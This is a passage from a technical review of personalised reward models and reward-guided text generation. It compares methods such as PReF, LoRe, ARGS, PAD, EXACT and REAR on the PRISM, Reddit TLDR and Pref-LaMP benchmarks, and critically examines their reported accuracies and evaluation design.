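Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated people. For their Attributes dataset, they had a language model play users with two traits each, such as a liking for short or formal answers, and choose between answers. The 84 possible pairs of traits gave 84 users with 100 choices each. The reward model was small (half a billion parameters). With fewer than ten choices from a new user, PReF ranked answers 10 to 15% better than a global reward model, measured by AUC-ROC, on which guessing scores 50%. When the rewards were used to select answers, PReF's win rate over unpersonalised answers was more than 25% higher than the global model's.

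On the same dataset, VPL scored 78% after 5 choices and 80% after 20, while PReF went from 77% to 85% and PAL from 56% to 61%. These figures are AUC-ROC according to the paper's text but win rates according to the table's caption, so only the order of the methods is reliable.

Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF. Each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using features trained on the simulated Attributes users. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

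This is the best evidence for PReF, since real people judged answers written for them. But the study did not compare PReF with prompting. Putting the same 15 choices in GPT-4o's prompt and asking it to adapt its answer might have worked as well. The volunteers also did not see answers adapted to someone else's weights, so some of the 67% may reflect changes that most people would like.

One test compares PReF with prompting on PRISM, a dataset whose participants had each written instructions for how an assistant should behave. Answers generated with these instructions in the prompt beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF reached 76.7% with 5 choices and 80.2% with 10. The gap is large, but a language model played the participants, both when making the choices PReF learned from and when judging the answers. The prompt also contained only the participant's instructions, not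 the 5 or 10 choices. The result therefore suggests that choices can carry information that people leave out of their instructions, but it doesn't show that a trained reward uses those choices better than a prompt would.

### The authors' own tests of LoRe

Bose and colleagues measured only reward accuracy. They did not generate any text with LoRe, and their baselines did not include a prompted model.

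LoRe's first test dataset, PersonalLLM, uses simulated users whose tastes are weighted averages of ten existing reward models. After nine choices per new user, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy in the most varied setting, against 86.4% for a global reward model. However, these users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, because LoRe also assumes weights that are positive and add up to 1. The test pairs were also easy, because each compared a user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The result therefore mainly confirms that LoRe can recover this structure when it exists.

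Reddit TLDR is a harder test, in which real annotators chose between two summaries of a post. After removing annotators with few judgements, Bose and colleagues had 40, and they used half for training and treated the other half as new users. Each new user supplied 50 choices. With 100 choices from each training user, LoRe scored 66.2% and the global model 60.0%. With 150, LoRe scored 66.7% and the global model 64.3%, so the extra training data cut LoRe's advantage from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

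The most striking result was on PRISM, where LoRe scored 71.0% with an average of only 3.87 choices from each new user. The global model scored 61.0%, and PAL and VPL both scored lower than that. If the result holds up, it would be strong evidence for reward factorisation, because it used only a few choices from each person and those people were real.

### PRISM and its simulated version

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is the main source of real personal preferences in this literature. It contains 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries held with 21 language models. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), participants rated the answers they received in the first turn, and the model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation. Researchers turn the ratings into preference pairs by matching a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated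 one. Because people held their own conversations, two participants almost never rated the same answers.

PReF's SVD needs that kind of overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues say they could not use the original choices for this reason, so they added simulated ones instead. They followed a published protocol, PERSONA, which reports a high correlation between such simulated choices and human ones.

Rezk and colleagues examined the released code and data. The code prompts GPT-4o-mini to predict, from a description of a participant, which of two answers that person would prefer. The data contain 1,809 pairs of answers, each with choices for exactly 50 of 1,200 users, for a total of 90,450 choices. Rezk and colleagues obtained about 27,000 choices from the real conversations, with no systematic overlap between users. They argue that PReF's results on the denser dataset are not comparable with results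 on the real data and may not apply to real people.

The density of the data is a problem because few services could get 50 people to judge every pair. A more basic problem is that the choices were simulated. GPT-4o-mini had only a description of each participant, so a reward model that predicts its choices has learned how GPT-4o-mini responds to descriptions. Real people are less consistent and have tastes that no description mentions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for a large dataset in which many real people judge the same answers. Their study with volunteers avoids part of the problem because it used real choices, although the features came from simulated users.

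In their work on LoRe, Bose and colleagues used PRISM's real choices, but Rezk and colleagues report that the released code does not reproduce the published PRISM result. They blame errors in how the dataset was prepared and cite a public report on the code's website.

### Later results on the real PRISM data

A later study by another group, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the doubts about LoRe's result. Cai, Li and colleagues ran LoRe on the real PRISM data, using features from the same family of reward models and a very similar split of users. Like Bose and colleagues, they averaged over 20 random splits. LoRe scored about eight points lower than in the original paper and slightly lower than the global model. The table gives reward accuracy (%) on new users in the three papers.

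| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 61.0 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| PReF | – | – | 62.7 |
| Prompted judge (SynthesizeMe) | – | 63.4 | – |
| Meta reward modelling | – | 64.9 | – |

The columns come from different splits and different base models, so small differences between them mean little. The table's figures from Rezk and colleagues cover all the test choices. The figures in their main text use one choice per user and are higher (77.9% for the global model and 74.3% for PReF) but much noisier. Rezk and colleagues also tested LoRe under poor conditions, with a half-billion-parameter model trained from scratch instead of features from a strong existing reward model. A variant that alternates between training the features and training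 the weights scored 60.3%. The run by Cai and colleagues is therefore the fairer check and the main reason to doubt the 71.0%.

The global models do about equally well in the two later studies. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.00% for another global model, trained on PRISM with a seven-billion-parameter base and tested on people it had not seen. A reward model can thus reach about 64% on this dataset without knowing anything about the individual, and no personalised method in the two later studies does much better. The results are consistent with two explanations. A few choices may reveal too little about a person, or PRISM participants may often have rated answers by qualities that most people value, such as correctness, which would leave little room for personal taste.

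Cai and colleagues propose meta reward modelling to make better use of a few choices. Our researcher's weights started at zero and, with only three choices, stayed close to it. Meta reward modelling learns a better starting point from other users. In training, it uses some of a user's choices to move the weights one step from the shared starting point, then tests how well the new weights predict that user's other choices. It then adjusts the starting point and the features to improve the predictions after this one step, with more emphasis on users whose choices it predicts badly. The published version has only two base rewards.

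On PRISM, this raised accuracy for new users from the global model's 64.2% to 64.9%, or to 65.2% with features from a newer reward model. On Reddit TLDR, where each new user supplied 50 choices, it scored 69.5%, against 68.2% for the global model and 68.8% for LoRe. So personal weights help a little when there are more choices to learn from. Rezk and colleagues also found LoRe much more accurate than the global model on TLDR (82.6% against 73.7%), with 100 choices available per new user.

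Cai and colleagues also claim an advantage for the hardest users, since their method scored 37.9% on the worst tenth, compared with 35.9% without the learned starting point. Both scores may be low largely by chance. The count of PRISM choices in *PEBS* suggests about ten test choices per person after half are set aside for training. If the method were 65% accurate for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% on ten choices each, so a very low score is weak evidence that a person has unusual taste.

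Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) address this uncertainty in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They represent each user as a range of plausible weights instead of a single vector, and give uncertain estimates less influence in training. They report better results than all their baselines on three benchmarks, including for users who have made few choices.

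Cai and colleagues also include a prompted baseline, which the LoRe paper lacked. This baseline, SynthesizeMe, has a language model infer a persona from the user's past choices, then asks the model, with the persona in its prompt, which of two answers the user would prefer. With Llama-3.1-8B and no fine-tuning, it scored 63.4% on new PRISM users, about the same as LoRe. On TLDR it scored 66.3%, 2.5 points below LoRe and also below the global model. Because the method is slow, they tested it on only a quarter of each user's choices, so its scores are less certain than the others.

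## Steering generation with a personal reward: ARGS, PAD and EXACT

PReF and LoRe score finished answers. ARGS is the simplest way to use such scores during generation.

### One step of ARGS

For each candidate v on the generator's shortlist of the k most likely next tokens, ARGS computes

score(v) = log P(v | text so far) + λ × r(text so far + v)

where P is the generator's probability, r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight on the reward. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next token.

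Suppose the system is about to write the first word of our researcher's bee title, with k = 3 and one token per word.

| First word | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 50% | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| Urban | 30% | −1.20 | 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Do | 10% | −2.30 | 1.2 | −1.70 | 0.10 |

With λ at 0.5, the system picks "Foraging", which the generator would have picked without the reward. With λ at 2, it picks "Do", and the title will probably become a question. "Do" has a reward 1.0 higher than "Foraging" but a log-probability 1.61 lower, so λ has to exceed 1.61 for the system to pick it. If "Do" had been the generator's fourth choice, it would have missed the shortlist, and no value of λ could have selected it.

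Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a general reward model for helpful and harmless answers, not a personal one. They used LLaMA-7B as the generator, with k at 10 and λ at 1.5. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always taking the most likely token, but the same reward model both guided generation and scored the results. GPT-4, which was not used for guidance, rated the ARGS answer as better or equal on 64.33% of 300 prompts.

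When λ, the weight on the reward, was raised too far, the finished answers scored lower on that same reward on average. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term gains. Another possible cause is that the scores for unfinished text are unreliable.

### Scoring unfinished answers

The reward model in ARGS learned from comparisons of complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that such training does not constrain the scores of partial answers, so two reward models that agree on every finished title can still disagree on every fragment. In the extreme case, a reward model gives zero to all unfinished text and the correct reward once the last token is in place. Its reward accuracy could be perfect, but it would guide ARGS only in choosing the final token. In the example above, the training data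 did not determine the 1.2 for "Do".

The theorem shows only that the scores can be arbitrary. A neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so a real reward model may still handle fragments tolerably well. To test how much this matters, Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on fragments too. They cut both answers in a preference pair at the same length and assumed that the preferred answer's fragment was also better. If our researcher prefers "Do city bees travel further for food?" to "Foraging distances of urban honeybees", the reward model also learns to score "Do city bees" above "Foraging distances of". With enough data, a fragment's score reflects how likely a text that begins with it is to be preferred.

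Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT2-large as the generator, a separate reward model gave ARGS an average score of 1.57. The version trained on fragments scored 2.06 with the same rule for picking tokens, and 2.36 when it sampled tokens at random in proportion to their scores. GPT-4 rated the sampled summaries as at least as good as those from ARGS in 73% of comparisons. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, training on fragments may not have helped, because the average reward rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, a gain smaller than the standard errors of about 0.19.

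Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, also had poor results with ARGS. It scored below best-of-N selection in all 12 combinations of dataset, generator and reward model, which they attribute to using reward models built for whole answers. However, best-of-N selection kept the highest-reward draft out of 1,024, which would be hard to match for any method that writes a single answer.

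*GenARM* (2024) changes the form of the reward model. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward model is itself a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

r(answer) = log Q(token 1) + log Q(token 2 | token 1) + …

Here Q is the reward model's probability for each token, given the request and the text before it. Training still uses preference pairs of complete answers and pushes the preferred answer's total reward above the other's. The total is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own reward. During generation, the system multiplies this token reward by a weight and adds it to the generator's log-probability.

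With a weight of 1, this is the same as multiplying two probabilities. Suppose Q gives "Do" 60% and "Foraging" and "Urban" 10% each. The products are 0.06 for "Do", 0.05 for "Foraging" and 0.03 for "Urban", so "Do" has the highest score. A single pass through the reward model gives Q for every possible next token, while ARGS has to score each candidate separately.

This form also helps determine the scores of fragments. At each step, the probabilities Q gives to all possible tokens must add up to 1, so if the data fixed the relative rewards of all complete answers to a request, only one set of token rewards would fit. An ordinary reward model could still score fragments in any way. But real data cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so even with GenARM they don't fully determine which tokens made the preferred answer better.

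### PAD: a token reward that depends on the user

GenARM can serve several preferences by training a reward model for each and adding them up with chosen weights, according to *UniARM* (2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, instead train one reward model that reads the preference. The preference is a description in words, such as a wish for humorous answers. The reward model, built on Llama-3-8B, turns this description into a vector of weights w and each candidate token into a vector of features. The reward is their inner product, as in PReF and LoRe, but for one token at a time:

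r(token) = w · log(P_trained / P_original)

The features measure how much training raised or lowered the reward model's probabilities for the token. Training first holds w fixed while the model learns the features, then freezes the features while the model learns to produce w from a description. To choose each token, PAD adds the reward to the generator's log-probability for each of the ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest total.

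PAD was trained with synthetic descriptions and tested without any real person's history. To use it, someone would first have to describe our researcher's taste in words.

In the main tests, the generator was Llama-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions using only example answers. The prompted baseline put the same description in the generator's prompt. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the unpersonalised generator on two prompt sets, P-Soups and HelpSteer2. Each cell gives PAD's win rate (%), then prompting's.

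| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, one preference at a time | 74 / 70 | 92 / 90 | 88 / 74 | 84 / 78 |
| HelpSteer2, one preference at a time | 62 / 56 | 87 / 82 | 92 / 86 | 80 / 75 |
| P-Soups, all three together | 63 / 70 | 87 / 87 | 83 / 71 | 78 / 76 |
| HelpSteer2, all three together | 43 / 51 | 77 / 82 | 88 / 47 | 69 / 60 |

PAD scored five or six points higher than prompting when answers had to satisfy one preference at a time. When they had to satisfy all three, prompting did as well or better on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PAD's overall lead came entirely from humour.

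The comparison is fair in that both methods received the same description of the user and GPT-4 did not guide the writing. PAD's reward model had trained on these three preferences, but Chen and colleagues also tested three that were not in its training data (expert, informative and creative). PAD beat prompting in all eight combinations of these new preferences and their opposites.

The choice of generator is a bigger concern, because prompting depends on how well the generator follows instructions. Chen and colleagues also tested PAD on the more thoroughly tuned instruct version of Llama-3-8B, where PAD won 85% of comparisons with the unguided model, but they report no prompting result for that generator. On a separate reward model for humour, the instruct version scored 1.59 without guidance, while the SFT version with PAD scored 1.50 on one set of prompts and 1.57 on the other. Better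 general tuning could therefore have provided much of PAD's gain in humour, and it might also have made prompting more effective.

### EXACT: choosing style words for the prompt

Three methods from 2026 also report beating prompted baselines, but none of them trains a reward model. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, use the user's choices to decide what to put in the prompt. They start from a fixed list of 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic". For each past choice, EXACT looks for three attributes that make the generator favour the answer the user picked. It measures this as

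log P(preferred answer | request, attributes) − log P(rejected answer | request, attributes)

There are 11,480 possible sets of three attributes. EXACT avoids trying them all by finding the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, then a third, which takes 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 trials. It stores the three attributes with the request they came from. When a new request arrives, EXACT uses an embedding search to find the most similar past request and adds that request's attributes to the prompt. This is a form of retrieval that supplies three style words instead of past texts.

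Yu and colleagues match attributes to requests because a person's preferences can change with the subject. One person in their data preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. With all three generators, retrieving attributes for each request worked better than using one fixed set per user.

The main test measures policy accuracy on PRISM and on the Reddit summaries that LoRe also used. The baselines are a prompt containing the user's past requests and choices, a reward model fine-tuned separately for each user, and Drift, an earlier method that gives each user a weight for every attribute and adjusts token probabilities to match. The table gives accuracy in percent.

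| Data and generator | History in prompt | Drift | Per-user reward model | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 66.6 |
| PRISM, Gemma-2-9B | 59.3 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8 | 56.2 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| Reddit, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| Reddit, Gemma-2-9B | 63.6 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 66.0 |
| Reddit, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 60.3 |

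The prompted baseline had the same choices, so EXACT seems to make better use of them than a prompt that simply lists them. It is less clear that the gain comes from personalisation. Global reward models reach about 64% on PRISM with no information about the user, close to EXACT's 66%, although the users and splits differ. Yu and colleagues did not compare EXACT with a global reward model or test it with another user's attributes. Their per-user reward models each had only about 16 choices to learn from on PRISM and lacked the shared features that PReF and LoRe rely on, so their low scores are weak evidence about trained rewards in general.

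The PRISM results also look more precise than they can be. Each run covered ten users with about four test choices each, so one choice changes accuracy by about 2.5 points. Chance alone should produce a standard deviation of seven or eight points between runs with different users, but the reported standard deviations are about one point or less.

To evaluate generated text, Gemini-3-Flash read the user's past choices and compared two summaries for each of 150 requests. EXACT beat the baseline in 72% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the generator, while the per-user reward model won 64% to 71% and Drift won 66% to 69%. The paper describes the baseline inconsistently. The text calls it the "Base approach", the paper's name for the prompt with history, but the table calls it a "pure base LLM". If the table is right, this test includes no prompt with the user's history, and the win rates show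 only that EXACT beats an unpersonalised generator. Gemini did not help choose the attributes, but it inferred the user's taste from the same choices that EXACT used.

### REAR: giving the prompt more weight

A generator can read a preference in its prompt and still give it too little weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, address this by scoring each draft twice with the generator itself, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it:

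score = log P(draft | request) + w × [log P(draft | request, preference) − log P(draft | request)]

The bracketed term measures how much more likely the draft becomes when the generator is given the preference. With w = 1, the score is the draft's log-probability under the ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues set w to 20.

In their example, someone who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study maths. Suppose that without the preference, a draft about maths games has a log-probability of −30 and a draft about study groups has −36. With the preference, the figures become −31 and −33. At w = 1, the games draft still scores higher. At w = 20, it scores −30 − 20 = −50, while the study-group draft scores −36 + 60 = 24.

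REAR uses this score either to pick the best of 16 complete drafts or to guide a tree search that writes an answer in stages and continues from the highest-scoring partial drafts. The main benchmark was PrefEval, in which a user mentions a preference in conversation and later asks a related question. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Stated preferences, score | Choosing the suitable option, accuracy (%) |
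|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| Best of 16, generator prompted as judge | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| Best of 16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 |

All four methods had access to the same preference. The method in the second row is the most useful comparison for REAR because it also used the same generator to choose among 16 drafts. REAR beat it by about five points on stated preferences and 3.5 on the choice task. An LLM judge scored the stated-preference task, but the choice task has a fixed correct option, so a judge's scoring can't explain the improvement there. The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, one with detailed user descriptions (76.3 for the best of 16, against 75.3 for a single answer) and one for role-play (3.07 against 2.97).

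Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with a general reward model of eight billion parameters, which picked from the same number of drafts. REAR did better on three of four tasks, so giving more weight to a preference already in the prompt was more useful here than generic reward training. The comparison did not include a personalised reward model.

REAR has an advantage over a plain prompt in long conversations because computing its score without the preference requires knowing which text to remove. With five extra turns between the preference and the question, the single-answer score for stated preferences fell to 13.3, while REAR's tree search scored 33.4. A prompt that repeated the preference just before the question would have been a fairer baseline, but the main comparisons do not include one. After 100 extra turns, the single-answer score was 4.0 and REAR's was 7.2, so REAR also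 failed almost completely.

### PrefReward: matching drafts to a style profile

*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores drafts against the user's past writing, so its test is the closest of the four to the *LaMP* experiments. The system retrieves ten of the user's past texts with BM25 and runs the generator over each one. At every token, it records the probability the generator gives each of 41 style labels, such as "formal" or "vivid", of being the next word, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. It then averages them over all tokens and texts to get the user's style profile.

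The generator then writes ten drafts, and the system measures each draft in the same way. It keeps the draft with the smallest KL divergence from the profile, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a label's share in the draft and q is its share in the profile. With only two labels, suppose the profile is 70% "concise" and 30% "vivid". A draft with 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, and one with 30% and 70% has a divergence of 0.34, so the system keeps the first. These shares are a very indirect measure of style, because the generator is predicting the next word of a text, not describing how the text is written.

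The test used product reviews from LongLaMP, a version of *LaMP* for longer texts, and compared the output with what the user really wrote. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Generator | No history | BM25 retrieval | Contriever retrieval | PrefReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on the task | 26.0 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 33.9 |

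With Llama-2, retrieval made the reviews slightly worse than using no history, and PrefReward beat the unpersonalised generator by only 0.2 points. With Gemma, PrefReward beat retrieval by 1.1 points and no history by nearly eight. The larger gain probably didn't come just from picking among ten unpersonalised drafts by style. More likely, the drafts were generated with the user's history in the prompt, and PrefReward added the last 1.1 points.

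The paper does not say whether the retrieval baselines could also choose among ten drafts. A better control would generate ten drafts with retrieved history and pick one by a rule that ignores the user, such as choosing the draft most similar to the other nine. The evaluation compares the output with the user's own review, so neither an LLM judge nor the guiding score can inflate the result, but a margin this small could easily come from the extra drafts.

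## The direct comparison: Pref-LaMP

Rezk and colleagues built the Pref-LaMP benchmark to give a prompt and a shared personalised reward model the same choices from a user, then compare the results with what the user really wrote. PAD, EXACT, REAR and PrefReward each beat some form of prompting in their own papers' tests, but none of those tests made this comparison. Rezk and colleagues also re-tested several personalised reward models on two older datasets, Reddit TLDR and PRISM. The figures below come from the January 2026 second version of their paper, which first appeared in December 2025.

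### Turning titles into choices

Pref-LaMP uses the scholarly-title task from *LaMP*, so each user is a researcher with a record of abstracts and titles. A reward model also needs a rejected title for each abstract, which Rezk and colleagues took from a similar abstract found using embeddings. For the bee abstract, the preferred title would be "Do city bees travel further for food?", and the rejected one might be "Pesticide residues in urban hives". In an earlier attempt, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise them as machine-written, and a reward model could have scored well by doing the same.

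The shared parts of the reward models were trained on choices from 485 researchers. Another 126 researchers served as new users. Each researcher in both groups made about 49 choices. Some of each new user's choices were used to fit that person's weights or as examples in the prompt, and the rest were used for testing.

Every reward model started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model. They used ARGS to guide generators with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompted methods had no reward model. Their prompts contained eight of the user's past choices, each with its abstract, the preferred title and the rejected one. Rezk and colleagues picked them at random or by retrieval.

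### Examples overtake rewards as the generator grows

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, multiplied by 100, against the titles the researchers wrote.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 40.32 | 43.83 | 44.86 | 45.46 |
| Global reward model | 41.37 | 45.47 | 45.14 | 45.96 |
| Best personalised reward model | 41.40 | 45.47 | 45.16 | 45.97 |
| Eight random examples | 38.17 | 43.09 | 45.63 | 47.42 |
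| Eight retrieved examples | 39.95 | 43.96 | 46.82 | 48.90 |

With the two smaller generators, reward guidance did best, and random examples produced worse titles than giving the generator no information about the user. With the 3B generator, both random and retrieved examples beat reward guidance. With the 7B generator, retrieved examples scored 2.93 points higher than the best personalised reward model. For titles of about nine words, that is roughly one more matching word in every four titles.

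This crossover happens mainly because retrieved examples help larger generators more. Compared with zero-shot prompting, retrieved examples were 0.4 points worse with the smallest generator and 3.4 points better with the largest. Reward guidance added 1.1, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.5 points at the four sizes. One likely reason is that eight abstracts with two titles each make a long prompt, probably around two thousand tokens or more. A very small generator may miss the pattern or copy words from old titles into the new one. Reward guidance avoids this problem because it doesn't lengthen the prompt.

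The crossover is less sharp on ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account. Retrieved examples beat zero-shot prompting there at every generator size. They were only about 0.2 points behind the best reward models with the 0.5B generator, and they led by 3.7 points with the 7B generator. With the 7B generator they also led on BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and so gives some credit for paraphrases (72.2, against 70.8 for the best reward models and 70.2 for zero-shot prompting).

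The 3.4-point gain is much larger than the 0.8 points that retrieval gave FlanT5-XXL on this task in the original *LaMP* tests. The prompts in those tests had less room for past abstracts, and newer generators may also make better use of long prompts. But the users and prompts differ too, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

### The same titles without a personal reward

The global reward model has no information about the user, yet it scored within 0.03 points of the best personalised one at every model size. Fitting a reward to each researcher therefore made no visible difference to the titles, and personalisation does not explain the half-point gain over zero-shot prompting at 7B.

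It may not have been the reward either. LoRe, the global model and MPU-Avg (a simple method with a small network for each user) had reward accuracies of 65.6%, 85.0% and 67.3%, but with the 7B generator their titles scored 45.97, 45.96 and 45.92. Reward models that rank so many pairs differently should lead to different titles if they have much influence. The simplest explanation is that the reward had so little weight that it rarely changed a token. The half-point gain would then come from some other difference in how the two set-ups generate text. Running ARGS with a reward weight of zero would test this.

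Some of the other reward models did change the titles, but made them worse. VPL averaged 37.6 with the 7B generator, and its scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. A second global model, which scores an answer by averaging a reward over all its tokens, reached only 38.9, more than six points below zero-shot prompting.

How Rezk and colleagues chose the reward weight may have contributed to these failures. They picked it to maximise a combination of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and how predictable the text was to a language model. A weight that improves ranking can score highest on this combination even if it makes the titles worse. Tuning for ROUGE-1 alone would probably have helped the weakest methods, but nothing in the results suggests that it would have brought any of them level with retrieved examples at 7B.

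### Does better ranking lead to better writing?

Rezk and colleagues used rank correlations, including Kendall's τ, to test whether better reward accuracy leads to better text. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

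The Pref-LaMP results include nine reward models that guided the 7B generator, which makes 36 pairs. Based on average scores, reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 order 18 pairs the same way and 17 the opposite way, with one pair tied on reward accuracy, so τ is 1/36, or about 0.03. Policy accuracy and ROUGE-1 agree on 16 pairs and disagree on 20, so τ is −0.11. For two unrelated rankings of nine methods, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so these figures cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

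The individual cases are more convincing. PReF ranked the pairs at close to chance (51.5%) while the global model got 85.0% right, but their titles scored almost the same with the 7B generator (45.8 and 46.0). The global model that averages over tokens had the highest policy accuracy of the nine (78.4%) but produced some of the worst titles.

P-DPO shows the same thing without a separate reward model. It trains the generator directly on the pairs to make the preferred title more likely than the rejected one. Its policy accuracy was 77.6%, but its titles scored 40.65, only slightly above the 40.32 that the smallest generator scored without training. The results list the same P-DPO scores for all four model sizes, which suggests that only the smallest model was trained this way.

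Rezk and colleagues' tentative explanation is that one badly scored token has little effect on policy accuracy, which depends on the total score of an existing title, but can change everything that follows during generation. If the system starts our researcher's title with "Pesticide", the rest will probably be about pesticides, however accurately the reward model would have ranked the finished title.

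### A flaw in policy accuracy

Part of the mismatch comes from how the paper defines policy accuracy. With reward guidance, the score of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

score = Σ [log P(token | text so far) + λ × r(text so far + token)]

The symbols are the same as in ARGS. An eight-token title contributes eight reward terms. Seven of these are scores for unfinished titles, and such scores can be unreliable.

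The sum also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose our researcher's title has eight tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the rejected title has five tokens with an average of −2.0. If every token's reward is zero, the sums are −12 and −10, so the rejected title scores higher. If every token's reward is 1 instead, with λ at 1, the sums are −4 and −5, so her title scores higher.

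Adding a constant to every reward can raise or lower policy accuracy without changing any generated title. ARGS makes the same choices because every candidate for the next token gets the same bonus. Reward accuracy doesn't change either, and the constant is arbitrary for most reward models, so it should not matter.

For the plain generator and in-context examples, Rezk and colleagues instead divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example, this gives −1.5 and −2.0, so her title scores higher without any reward. Comparisons of policy accuracy between prompted and reward-guided methods therefore mix the effects of reward and length. The ROUGE scores don't have this problem, which is a good reason to rely on them more.

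### Judging text by the reward that guided it

ROUGE needs a text written by the user, which most datasets lack. Researchers often have the reward model score the answers it guided instead, and count the method as successful if those answers get higher rewards than unguided ones.

This evaluation is circular. Suppose a reward model has learned that our researcher likes question marks but not that she likes plain words. Guided generation might then produce "Apian foraging radii: an urban expansion?", which the reward model would score highly but she would not. Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward is called reward hacking. The reward model can't detect the problem, because the flaw that produced the bad title also affects the evaluation.

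In Pref-LaMP, GenARM won nearly 100% of comparisons with zero-shot prompting when judged by its own reward. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.5 points higher than zero-shot prompting with the 0.5B generator, but lower with the other three, by 0.3, 1.6 and 0.3 points. GenARM adds its reward to the score of each candidate token, so a high win rate on that reward mainly shows that the decoding works as designed. GenARM is not personalised here, but a personalised reward could have the same problem.

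### LoRe succeeds on Reddit summaries

One trained method does much better on the Reddit TLDR summaries. Ten annotators supplied the training data, averaging about 2,100 choices each, and 31 new users had 100 choices each. The reward model, SmolLM2-135M, has only 135 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with policy accuracy for three generator sizes.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 360M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
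|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Global reward model | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 |

LoRe beat the plain generator by 16 to 20 points and the global reward model by more than 20, the best result for a personalised reward model in the study by Rezk and colleagues. A reward with two features was enough to capture real differences between people because each person had made so many choices and the preferences were what Rezk and colleagues describe as simple binary ones about style.

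Rezk and colleagues take this result as evidence that LoRe works for guiding generation. However, the experiment measured only ranking, and no one scored summaries generated with LoRe's guidance. LoRe's policy accuracy is almost the same for all three generators and close to its reward accuracy, so the generator's own probabilities seem to have had little influence on the ranking. This would happen if the weight on the reward were very high. They chose this weight to maximise policy accuracy on the training users. Such a high weight could produce poor summaries, as happened in the original ARGS experiments when the weight was too high.

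This comparison has no result for in-context examples. Yu and colleagues, who developed EXACT, measured 54% to 64% on Reddit summaries with the user's history in the prompt, using generators of seven to nine billion parameters. Their users and splits were different, but LoRe's 81% is so much higher that LoRe probably ranks these summaries better than a simple prompt. These results don't show which of the two writes better summaries.

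### PRISM: no clear winner

The re-test on PRISM used 1,232 people for training and 139 as new users, with about 14 choices each. Reward accuracy correlated weakly with policy accuracy (τ between 0.17 and 0.29, compared with 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries).

Rezk and colleagues also write that VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a reward accuracy 9.5 points below the global model's, and call this "a complete ranking inversion". The full results in their appendix support this for only two of the four generators:

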